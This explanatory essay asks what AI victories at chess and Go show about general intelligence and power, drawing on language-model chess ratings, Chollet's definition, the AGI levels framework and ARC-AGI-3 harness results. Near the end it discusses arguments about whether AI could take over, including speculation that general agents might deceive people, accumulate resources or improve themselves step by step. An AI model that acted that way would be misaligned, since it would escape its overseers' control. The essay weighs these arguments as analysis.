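A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece that is likely to follow. Its training text includes chess games in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". If a tester gives it a game's moves so far, it can add another move much as it would continue a sentence. The tester can also describe the position, usually in a short code called FEN, which goes through the board row by row, with a letter for each piece and a number for each run of empty squares. For example, "4P3" means four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares.

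Neither format gives the model a board. Deep Blue's chips generated only legal moves, but a language model can write illegal ones. A model that plays from a list of moves has to work out where every piece stands, and if it makes a mistake, it may try to move a bishop that its opponent captured ten moves earlier. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play much better by having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. Willison (2024), a programmer, described the experiment and explained the repetition as a way to help the model reconstruct the board.

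Listing the legal moves for the model is a simpler remedy. *ChessArena* (2025) found that Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking gave an illegal move 8.7 percent of the time without such a list and 0.3 percent with one. For a small model with extra training in chess, the rate fell from 30.7 to 0.2 percent. If the chance of an illegal move were 8.7 percent on every turn, a model would get through 40 moves without one less than 3 percent of the time.

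Some answers would be wrong in any position because they are not valid chess notation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that this was true of 14.4 percent of Claude Opus's answers, compared with less than 1 percent of GPT-5's.

### What ratings they reach

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models, each in 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. At every turn, the models could ask for a diagram of the board and a list of legal moves. Ordinary language models won 0.7 percent of their games on average. They lost 72 percent of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly giving invalid moves, and most of the rest were draws.

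Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, won 45 percent of their games on average. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium reasoning setting. Kolasani and colleagues then had it play a chess engine set below full strength. At its low reasoning setting, o3 earned a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale. They describe that rating as only slightly above average.

In August 2025 o3 also won a public knockout tournament between eight language models, taking every round 4–0, according to Chessdom. Google and Kaggle organized it to launch Game Arena, a platform where AI models play each other. Language models played games "not very well atm", according to the launch announcement quoted in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*. A four-game match can't measure strength precisely, so the organizers planned to base their ranking on over a hundred matches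 between every pair of models (Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*). They reported playing more than 40 per pair, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. The models received only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. The estimated human rating was 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok.

One test rated o3 at 758 and another at 1686. The tests used different scales, and the first ran o3 on its low reasoning setting. Kolasani and colleagues also found that results varied widely with the format of the conversation. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) complain in *ChessQA* that evaluations of language models at chess have been ad hoc and narrow, and o3's two ratings illustrate this.

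By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena chess ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) credits them with pattern recognition and "intuition" that mirrors human play, because their written reasoning refers to pawn structure and king safety. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, and a model's written reasoning may not show how it chose the move.

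The best like-for-like comparison comes from Princeton. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had three leading language models play full games against eight chess programs of known strength. The models received the position in FEN, reasoned at length, and had no chess program to consult. Everything in the table is on the rating scale of the chess website Lichess:

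| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, limited to 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster, in fast games | 2730 |
| Stockfish, limited to 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, limited to 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Stockfish, limited to 10 positions per move | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat most people who play chess casually. Its rating implies that it would score between 4 and 5 points in 100 games against the median grandmaster, counting a draw as half a point. This slightly overstates its strength, because the grandmasters earned their ratings in games with only a few minutes on the clock.

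The engines were also running at a tiny fraction of their normal speed. Stockfish usually evaluates millions of positions a second, so 1,000 positions take it a thousandth of a second or less, and with that limit it still rated almost 400 points above Gemini. Each model played only 32 games because of the cost, which was often more than $15 for a single game by GPT-5.6 Sol. Ratings from so few games could easily be wrong by 100 points or more, so the order of Gemini and Sol is uncertain, but both are clearly weaker than a strong engine.

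Bhaskar and colleagues also checked single moves in 1,000 positions from human games. They counted a move as a mistake if it cut the player's expected result by 10 percent or more. Gemini avoided a mistake 89 percent of the time. At that rate it would make four or five mistakes in a 40-move game, and a strong opponent needs only one or two to win.

### Answering at once, reasoning, or using an engine

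There are three ways to test a general system at chess: having it answer immediately, letting it reason at length, and letting it write or run a chess engine.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 78 percent of 900 chess puzzles when told to answer immediately, without planning or checking. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers.) The earlier GPT-5.5 had solved 34 percent on the same test, which measures something like a player's first impression of the board. The post estimates that GPT-6 Astra could solve about half of the puzzles that take a person around a minute. A full game, however, requires dozens of good moves in a row, rather than the single good move needed for a puzzle.

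Puzzles can also be hard for strong players. The 100 positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) come from games that begin with six random moves by each side, so a model is unlikely to have seen them. Each has a single best move, and Epoch leaves out the most obvious captures. When Epoch published the set in December 2025, no leading model scored as high as 40 percent, even with plenty of room to reason. Five people rated 1700 to 2400 scored between 40 and 75 percent on samples of about 20 puzzles, which were slightly harder than the full set. Astra scored 78 percent on the forum post's puzzles, not Epoch's, so its score doesn't show that it has overtaken those players.

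A general system that could run the chess engine Stockfish would play better than any human, but its rating would measure Stockfish's ability rather than its own. The same would be true of a child who copied Stockfish's moves onto the board.

Writing an engine, as Deep Blue's builders did, is more impressive. It would show that a system could program and solve problems, though not that it could play chess itself. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this test. It used language models to find game-playing algorithms, and some of the resulting programs combined tree search with rules for evaluating positions. On a 9 by 9 Go board, these programs scored between about 0 and 16 percent against KataGo. Strong engines are the product of decades of work, so a newly written one is likely to be much weaker.

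The fairest way to test whether a broad system has also mastered chess is to let it reason at length without an engine, as tournament players do. Requiring immediate answers is too strict, since nobody would judge a grandmaster only by the first move that came to mind. A test of what a system can do in practice, though, should let it use its tools, just as people use calculators at work.

### Language-model designs that play like grandmasters

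It would be easy to conclude that language models play weak chess because they are built for text, but the design itself is not the obstacle. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues published a chess program based on the transformer, as language models are. It reached a rating of 2682, according to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025). That paper's own network, which has the design of the language model Llama but learned from chess data, reached about 2630. By its estimate, this is stronger than about 90 percent of grandmasters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general language model, was at around 1750. (These ratings come from games against Stockfish at various settings, so they don't line up exactly with the Lichess figures above.)

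These networks gained their strength by specializing, which can make them narrow. Another chess network in the same comparison, trained on games in which a strong engine always played White, reached an estimated rating of 2000 as White but lost every game as Black.

Bhaskar and colleagues tried to build one system that could play strong chess and explain it fluently. They connected a small language model to a chess network and trained it in seven rounds. In each round, the system analysed the positions after its most promising moves and learned from the combined analysis. The final system, QUEEN, reached a rating of 2697, almost level with the median grandmaster. Most of its strength came through the chess network. Early in training, the system was rated 1782 with that network, but a version without it did no better than a model that lost all 32 of its games.

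QUEEN explained its moves less well than it chose them. Its explanations scored 2.76 out of 5 for how accurately they used chess ideas such as forks and pins, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was also the judge, so it may have favored explanations like its own. But the result is consistent with earlier work on Go, cited in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), in which a language model recommended appropriate moves but explained them inaccurately.

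### Go

There is much less evidence about Go, and most of it concerns language models with special training in the game. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) trained one that could predict almost perfectly how the board would look after a move. This is hard because one stone can capture a large group and change much of the board. But the team decided that teaching the model to play would take too many resources, and they didn't measure its playing strength.

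*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) offers a set of Go problems, KataGo-Bench-1K, as an easier way to compare models than having them play full games. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings that several models earned by playing each other. The test is therefore a reasonable way to rank models, but it doesn't show how they would do against a professional. General language models are probably further behind at Go than at chess, since their training text contains far more about chess, but this is a guess.

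### How far breadth and mastery still come apart

Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, language models can do many things but have not mastered the game. People also have general ability, yet very few can beat a grandmaster. If breadth and mastery can each exist without the other, chess skill is a poor measure of how general a system is.

Deep Blue and AlphaZero showed that a system can master chess or Go without general intelligence, and later progress won't change that. Today's general models have not mastered these games, but that may change. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, whose puzzle results suggest that it would do better than the models in their table.

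If a general model reaches the level of a chess champion by reasoning alone, it will be hard to tell how much of its skill came from its general ability. A model that has read millions of chess games has had a kind of special training, even if it can do many other things. In 2024 Willison thought that only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess, and he put this down to their training data. A game that isn't in the training text would be a better test. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* is a step toward such a test. It uses the same kind of puzzles as the chess puzzle set, but Epoch keeps the name of the game secret.

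## What does mastery of one domain show about general capability or power?

Deep Blue mastered chess without being general, so winning a game can't prove that the winner is general. A win may still be evidence of generality, but the evidence is weaker if a narrow machine would often have won too. Broad ability also doesn't guarantee mastery of a particular game, since today's language models are broad but have not mastered chess.

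### How far a win should change a belief

Imagine 1,000 new machines whose insides nobody can examine. Suppose that 100 of them, or 10 percent, have general intelligence, and that a general machine has a 90 percent chance of mastering a certain game. (These are invented numbers, but the argument works the same way with others.)

If 100 of 1,000 machines are general and 90 of those master a game, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 900 narrow machines also master it. If 1 percent do, 90 of the 99 successful machines are general, so learning that a machine mastered the game should raise the estimated probability that it is general from 10 percent to about 91 percent. If 60 percent do, 540 narrow machines succeed, and the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent.

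| Chance that a narrow machine masters the game | General winners | Narrow winners | Chance that a winner is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 60% | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

General machines do equally well in every row. As narrow machines get better at the game, a win becomes weaker evidence of general capability, and in the last row it is no evidence at all.

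Hearst and Hofstadter in effect assumed the first row was right. They reasoned correctly that if narrow programs almost never reach the top, a champion program is very probably general. Their mistake was assuming the 1 percent, which they had no way to measure.

This calculation is unnecessary for Deep Blue. Its builders knew before the match that it wasn't general, because its chips could generate only chess moves, and no victory could have changed that. But the match changed the estimate for chess by showing that a narrow system could reach the top level, which made every later chess victory weaker evidence of general intelligence.

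The 90 percent is doubtful too. The broad language models that researchers have tested lose to grandmasters, as nearly all people do. If a general machine had a 5 percent chance of mastering chess, and a narrow one still had 60 percent, there would be 5 general winners and 540 narrow ones. Fewer than 1 winner in 100 would be general, so a win would count against generality. Similarly, anyone who heard only that a computer had won a chess tournament would sensibly guess that it was a chess engine rather than a chatbot.

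### Skill that builders can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by giving it prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's builders did, or more training data. Neither has to make the system better at handling situations it hasn't met, which is why narrow machines so often have a good chance of mastering a task.

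He illustrates the second way with a program that stores a huge list of situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one on the list. Such a program can barely deal with novelty, but with unlimited examples it could "solve" any video game. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar.

That comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGo. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far too many to store an example near each one, so AlphaGo's networks must have learned patterns that cover many positions. But the comparison fits KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups, where a slightly different version of a familiar trap worked again.

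Another of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. By this definition, two players with the same rating can differ greatly in intelligence, and no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many new skills.

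Chollet thinks it is reasonable to treat excellent chess as a sign of intelligence in people but not in machines, because people have to learn chess using abilities that also serve other purposes. He uses this to defend critics accused of the AI effect. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the engineers who worked out how to build it, and the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

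The view that a program's skill comes from its engineers fits Deep Blue better than AlphaGo Zero, which found corner sequences that no Go player knew, so its engineers can't have built them in. Chollet could answer that the engineers produced those discoveries by having the program play millions of practice games.

Some of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been used outside board games, but AlphaProof has since applied AlphaZero's methods to mathematics. However, DeepMind had to train a new system to do this.

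*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion written as a dialogue, doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills is all we mean by intelligence, though it grants that such efficiency is a sign of it. A practical objection to the definition is that an employer deciding whether to use a machine, or a government deciding whether to worry about one, may care more about what it can do than about how many examples it needed.

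### Two scales instead of one

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging machines by their abilities rather than by how they work. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) It grades performance and generality separately. The performance scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Level 2 begins at the median of that group, Level 3 at the top 10 percent, and Level 4 at the top 1 percent, while Level 5 means better than everyone. A general system gets the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, even if it does better on a few.

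| System | Performance | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue and AlphaGo | Level 4 | Narrow |
| AlphaZero and Stockfish | Level 5 | Narrow |
| ChatGPT in 2023 | Level 1 | General |

They call these placements approximate. A system can climb the whole performance scale without becoming any more general, as with Stockfish, which is at the top for performance but at the bottom for generality.

Morris and colleagues are closer to Chollet than they first appear, because they require a general system to be able to learn new skills. The framework's weak point is that it has only two grades of generality, so AlphaGo, which played one game, and AlphaZero, which learned three, both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, praise the separation of the two scales. But they object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose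 five grades of it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes. Chollet also treats generality as a matter of degree. He points out that even human intelligence is specialized, since people handle two-dimensional puzzles well but can hardly manage four-dimensional ones.

Measuring generality is harder than measuring performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels framework, concludes that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. A chess rating is precise by contrast, which may be one reason people use it as a measure.

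In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls it a fallacy to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any impressive result brings general AI closer. Commentators called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called its quiz-playing system Watson a first step into a new era. Mitchell takes the term "first-step fallacy" from Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

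She adds that people judge how hard a task is by how hard they find it. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging. She cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades is easy for people but was much harder than Go for machines, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what others are thinking. In the example of the 1,000 machines, how hard people find a game is a poor guide to how often a narrow machine will master it.

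Mitchell's argument is strongest against the assumption that every advance is a step toward general AI, but it doesn't show that no advance is. Her examples also include a description of the language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". That description has held up much better than the claims about Deep Blue and Watson, because later language models became the broadest systems anyone has built. Nobody could have predicted this difference from how impressive the systems were.

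### If chess was simple, what else might be?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that a surprisingly simple algorithm had turned out to be enough for expert chess, and speculated that the same might be true of other abilities, such as general reasoning. On this view, the fact that chess didn't require general intelligence is not evidence that general AI is far off, because it shows how badly we can overestimate the difficulty of a mental task.

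The example starts by assuming that 10 percent of new machines are general, before anyone has seen them play. Bostrom's argument is relevant to that share. If abilities that look hard often have simple solutions, the share may grow sooner than we expect.

Chess alone is weak evidence of how hard general reasoning will be to automate. Researchers chose it partly because its rules and goal are clear, and tasks like that are the most likely to have simple solutions. By contrast, Mitchell's examples, such as holding a conversation or walking down a crowded sidewalk, seemed easy but proved very hard for machines. She and Bostrom agree that our sense of difficulty is unreliable, but disagree about whether we are more likely to overestimate or underestimate the difficulty of general reasoning.

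Language models have since given Bostrom's speculation some support, because they have broad abilities and a fairly uniform design, though Hassabis thinks important pieces are still missing.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites Deep Blue and AlphaGo as evidence that machines can surpass the best humans at particular tasks, so human ability isn't a natural ceiling. Its evidence for generality is instead a trend toward flexible systems and the long-standing link between more computing power and more ability. This use of the two victories is sound because the paper doesn't treat them as evidence of breadth.

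### A test made of unfamiliar games

Chollet also tried to design a test that builders couldn't prepare for, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and published the first version in the 2019 paper. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The ARC Prize organization, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve all of them.

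Machines did badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first, then improved quickly. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own maker designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at several settings for how much it should reason:

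| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra did better on the lowest setting with the adapter than on the highest without it. News coverage, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already found in July that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

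The right score depends on the question. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing them. ARC Prize also thinks that a true AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows what the model can do when, like a person, it doesn't have to rebuild its train of thought from notes. It supplies memory but no knowledge of the games, so the higher score is not the kind of trick Chollet warned about.

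On the adapter, at its maximum setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. The number of actions matters more for Chollet's definition than the overall score does, because it measures how much experience the player needed with an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions even after machines could finish the games.

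ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and ARC Prize acknowledges that the real world is more complicated and open-ended.

Other systems soon caught up. By 22 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so at least some of the others probably had similar help.

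The same list shows how poorly a high score on one test can predict the score on the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on the first ARC test and 81.7 percent on the second, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which, unlike the first two, is interactive. Part of that drop may come from the harness, but the three tests share a designer and a purpose, and a person who did well on the first two would be unlikely to do so badly on the third.

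### Questions for the next victory

The estimate that matters most, how often a narrow machine would have done as well, is also the hardest to make. Four questions help with it:

| Question | Deep Blue at chess | AlphaZero at board games | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did its builders design it for the test? | Yes, down to the chips | Yes, with a separate network for each game | No, though they may have trained it on similar games |
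| Does the ability transfer? | No, not even to checkers | The method does, but a trained network doesn't | The same model also writes software and fills in forms |
| What did it need? | Chess knowledge from experts and a huge search | The rules and an enormous number of practice games | Vast earlier training, then few moves per game |
| Did a narrow route exist? | Yes | Yes | Nobody has shown one |

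A builder can prepare a system for a test even if the system is also meant for other uses. ARC Prize did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, some of which are public. ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems built specifically for the test and lists their results separately in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the first winner was The Duck, a small language model that treats each game as a programming problem and writes and runs code to solve it. If an entry like this reached Astra's score, Astra's result would be much weaker evidence of generality.

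Transfer is usually the most informative of the four. In the example of 1,000 machines, the game that narrow machines master 60 percent of the time has 90 general winners and 540 narrow ones, so a winner has a 14 percent chance of being general. All the winners could then be given a second, unrelated task, with no warning or retraining. If the general machines again succeed 90 percent of the time and the narrow ones only 1 percent, 81 general machines and about 5 narrow ones will pass. A machine that passes both tests then has a 94 percent chance of being general. The second task has to be very different from the first. Shogi would add little evidence to a win at chess, because a method that suits one may well suit the other.

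Asking what a system needed covers both ways Chollet says builders can produce skill. In a third setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way through, added another for the combat rules, then one to predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. In Chollet's terms, Astra was doing the work that Deep Blue's engineers did, on a very small scale. That is more impressive than a program that comes with a maze solver. The human testers had no such tools, though, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

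Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a narrow system could master a given task. In 1997 nobody knew how to build a narrow system that could beat a Go champion, but AlphaGo, a narrow system, beat one in 2016. When nobody has found a narrow method, it is wiser to treat its existence as unsettled than to put the probability at 1 percent.

### From capability to power

Even a system that passes all four tests may have little power to change the world around it. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave such power out of their definition. They count a system as general if it *can* do the tasks, whether or not anybody uses it, because laws, customs or safety concerns might prevent a capable system from being used. Similarly, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that to transform a society, a technology must keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions that build on it,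 besides having many uses.

Superhuman chess did not make AlphaZero influential outside chess. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters won one, even if they worked together and had a whole day for each move. Nobody has staged the match, but the prediction is plausible. The paper then emphasizes how little else happened as a result of AlphaZero's skill.

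One can reply that AlphaZero had no chance to be influential, since it could only choose moves. Barak and Edelman made a stronger argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They grant that AI systems may far surpass people in many fields, but doubt that such systems would take control by out-planning everyone in a kind of "3-dimensional chess".

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman distinguish between short-term goals, whose results people can judge on their own merits, and long-term goals, such as a strategy for a company over ten years. They count winning a chess game as short-term, along with designing a bridge. They expect AI to be extremely useful for short-term goals and to have much less of an advantage at long-term ones, for several reasons:

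- **The future gets harder to predict.** Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules of thumb by a wide margin for a few days ahead, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of economies and politics, where many people react to each other.
- **Long plans are hard to learn.** A chess program can try a move, see what happens and go back to the same position. Nobody can do that with a company. And if each step of a plan has, say, a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a learner will complete a 100-step plan 37 percent of the time but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts.
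- **Long plans are hard to trust.** The only explanation for a queen sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. A board of directors is unlikely to follow a machine blindly on those terms.
- **The cleverest people don't run things.** In Swedish army tests, men who went on to lead companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2, although they earned only a third as much.

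The Swedish figures are the weakest of these. They compare people with one another, so they can't show how well a mind far outside the human range would run a company. The argument from unpredictability is better, but it shows only that luck reduces the advantage of skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skill decides half of all contests and a coin toss decides the rest. A perfect strategist would then win 75 percent of single contests, but would win the majority of nine separate contests about 95 percent of the time. An agent that can compete many times and change its plans along the way doesn't need to see ten years ahead.

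General agents could also gain power without a long-range plan. Morris and colleagues mention speculation that such agents might deceive people, accumulate resources or improve themselves. A chess program can do none of these things, but a system that writes software, sends messages and handles money might do them one short-term task at a time. One reader commenting on the essay objected that a machine would need to beat people decisively at only one kind of long-range planning, so the essay's argument would have to rule out every kind.

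Barak and Edelman's main answer is that people will have AI too, so the contest would be between an AI with long-term goals and people using AI systems with short-term ones. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and they don't expect the first to have a large advantage.

In the 1990s and 2000s, such partnerships worked in chess, where teams of a person and an engine could consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner was no longer needed. Their case therefore depends on companies and countries differing from chess in this respect too.

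In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose splitting the vague idea of intelligence into capability and power, which they argue are different (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI. In a conversation summarized by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor also argued that even a capable system depends on human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world.

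In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that chess is misleading because "most tasks aren't like chess". He lists three things that limit what people can do. In chess the limit is computation, so a faster machine can go far beyond us. Writing, he suggests, has limits of its own that more computation doesn't remove, and medical research has to wait for new knowledge.

This is a useful way to sort tasks, but people have been wrong before about which tasks computers would be able to do. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, compares how Narayanan and Kapoor's essay may age to the history of chess. It also argues that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Even so, it grants that they may be closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035.

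The two games can't settle this disagreement. They show that a machine can become so strong that human help adds nothing when the rules are fixed and luck plays no part, but not how much skill helps when the rules change and chance matters. AlphaZero's lack of influence outside the board doesn't settle it either, because both sides would have predicted it. Deciding between the two sides would take evidence from systems that can act in many ways and compete against capable people with good tools, as in Barak and Edelman's example of the two companies.
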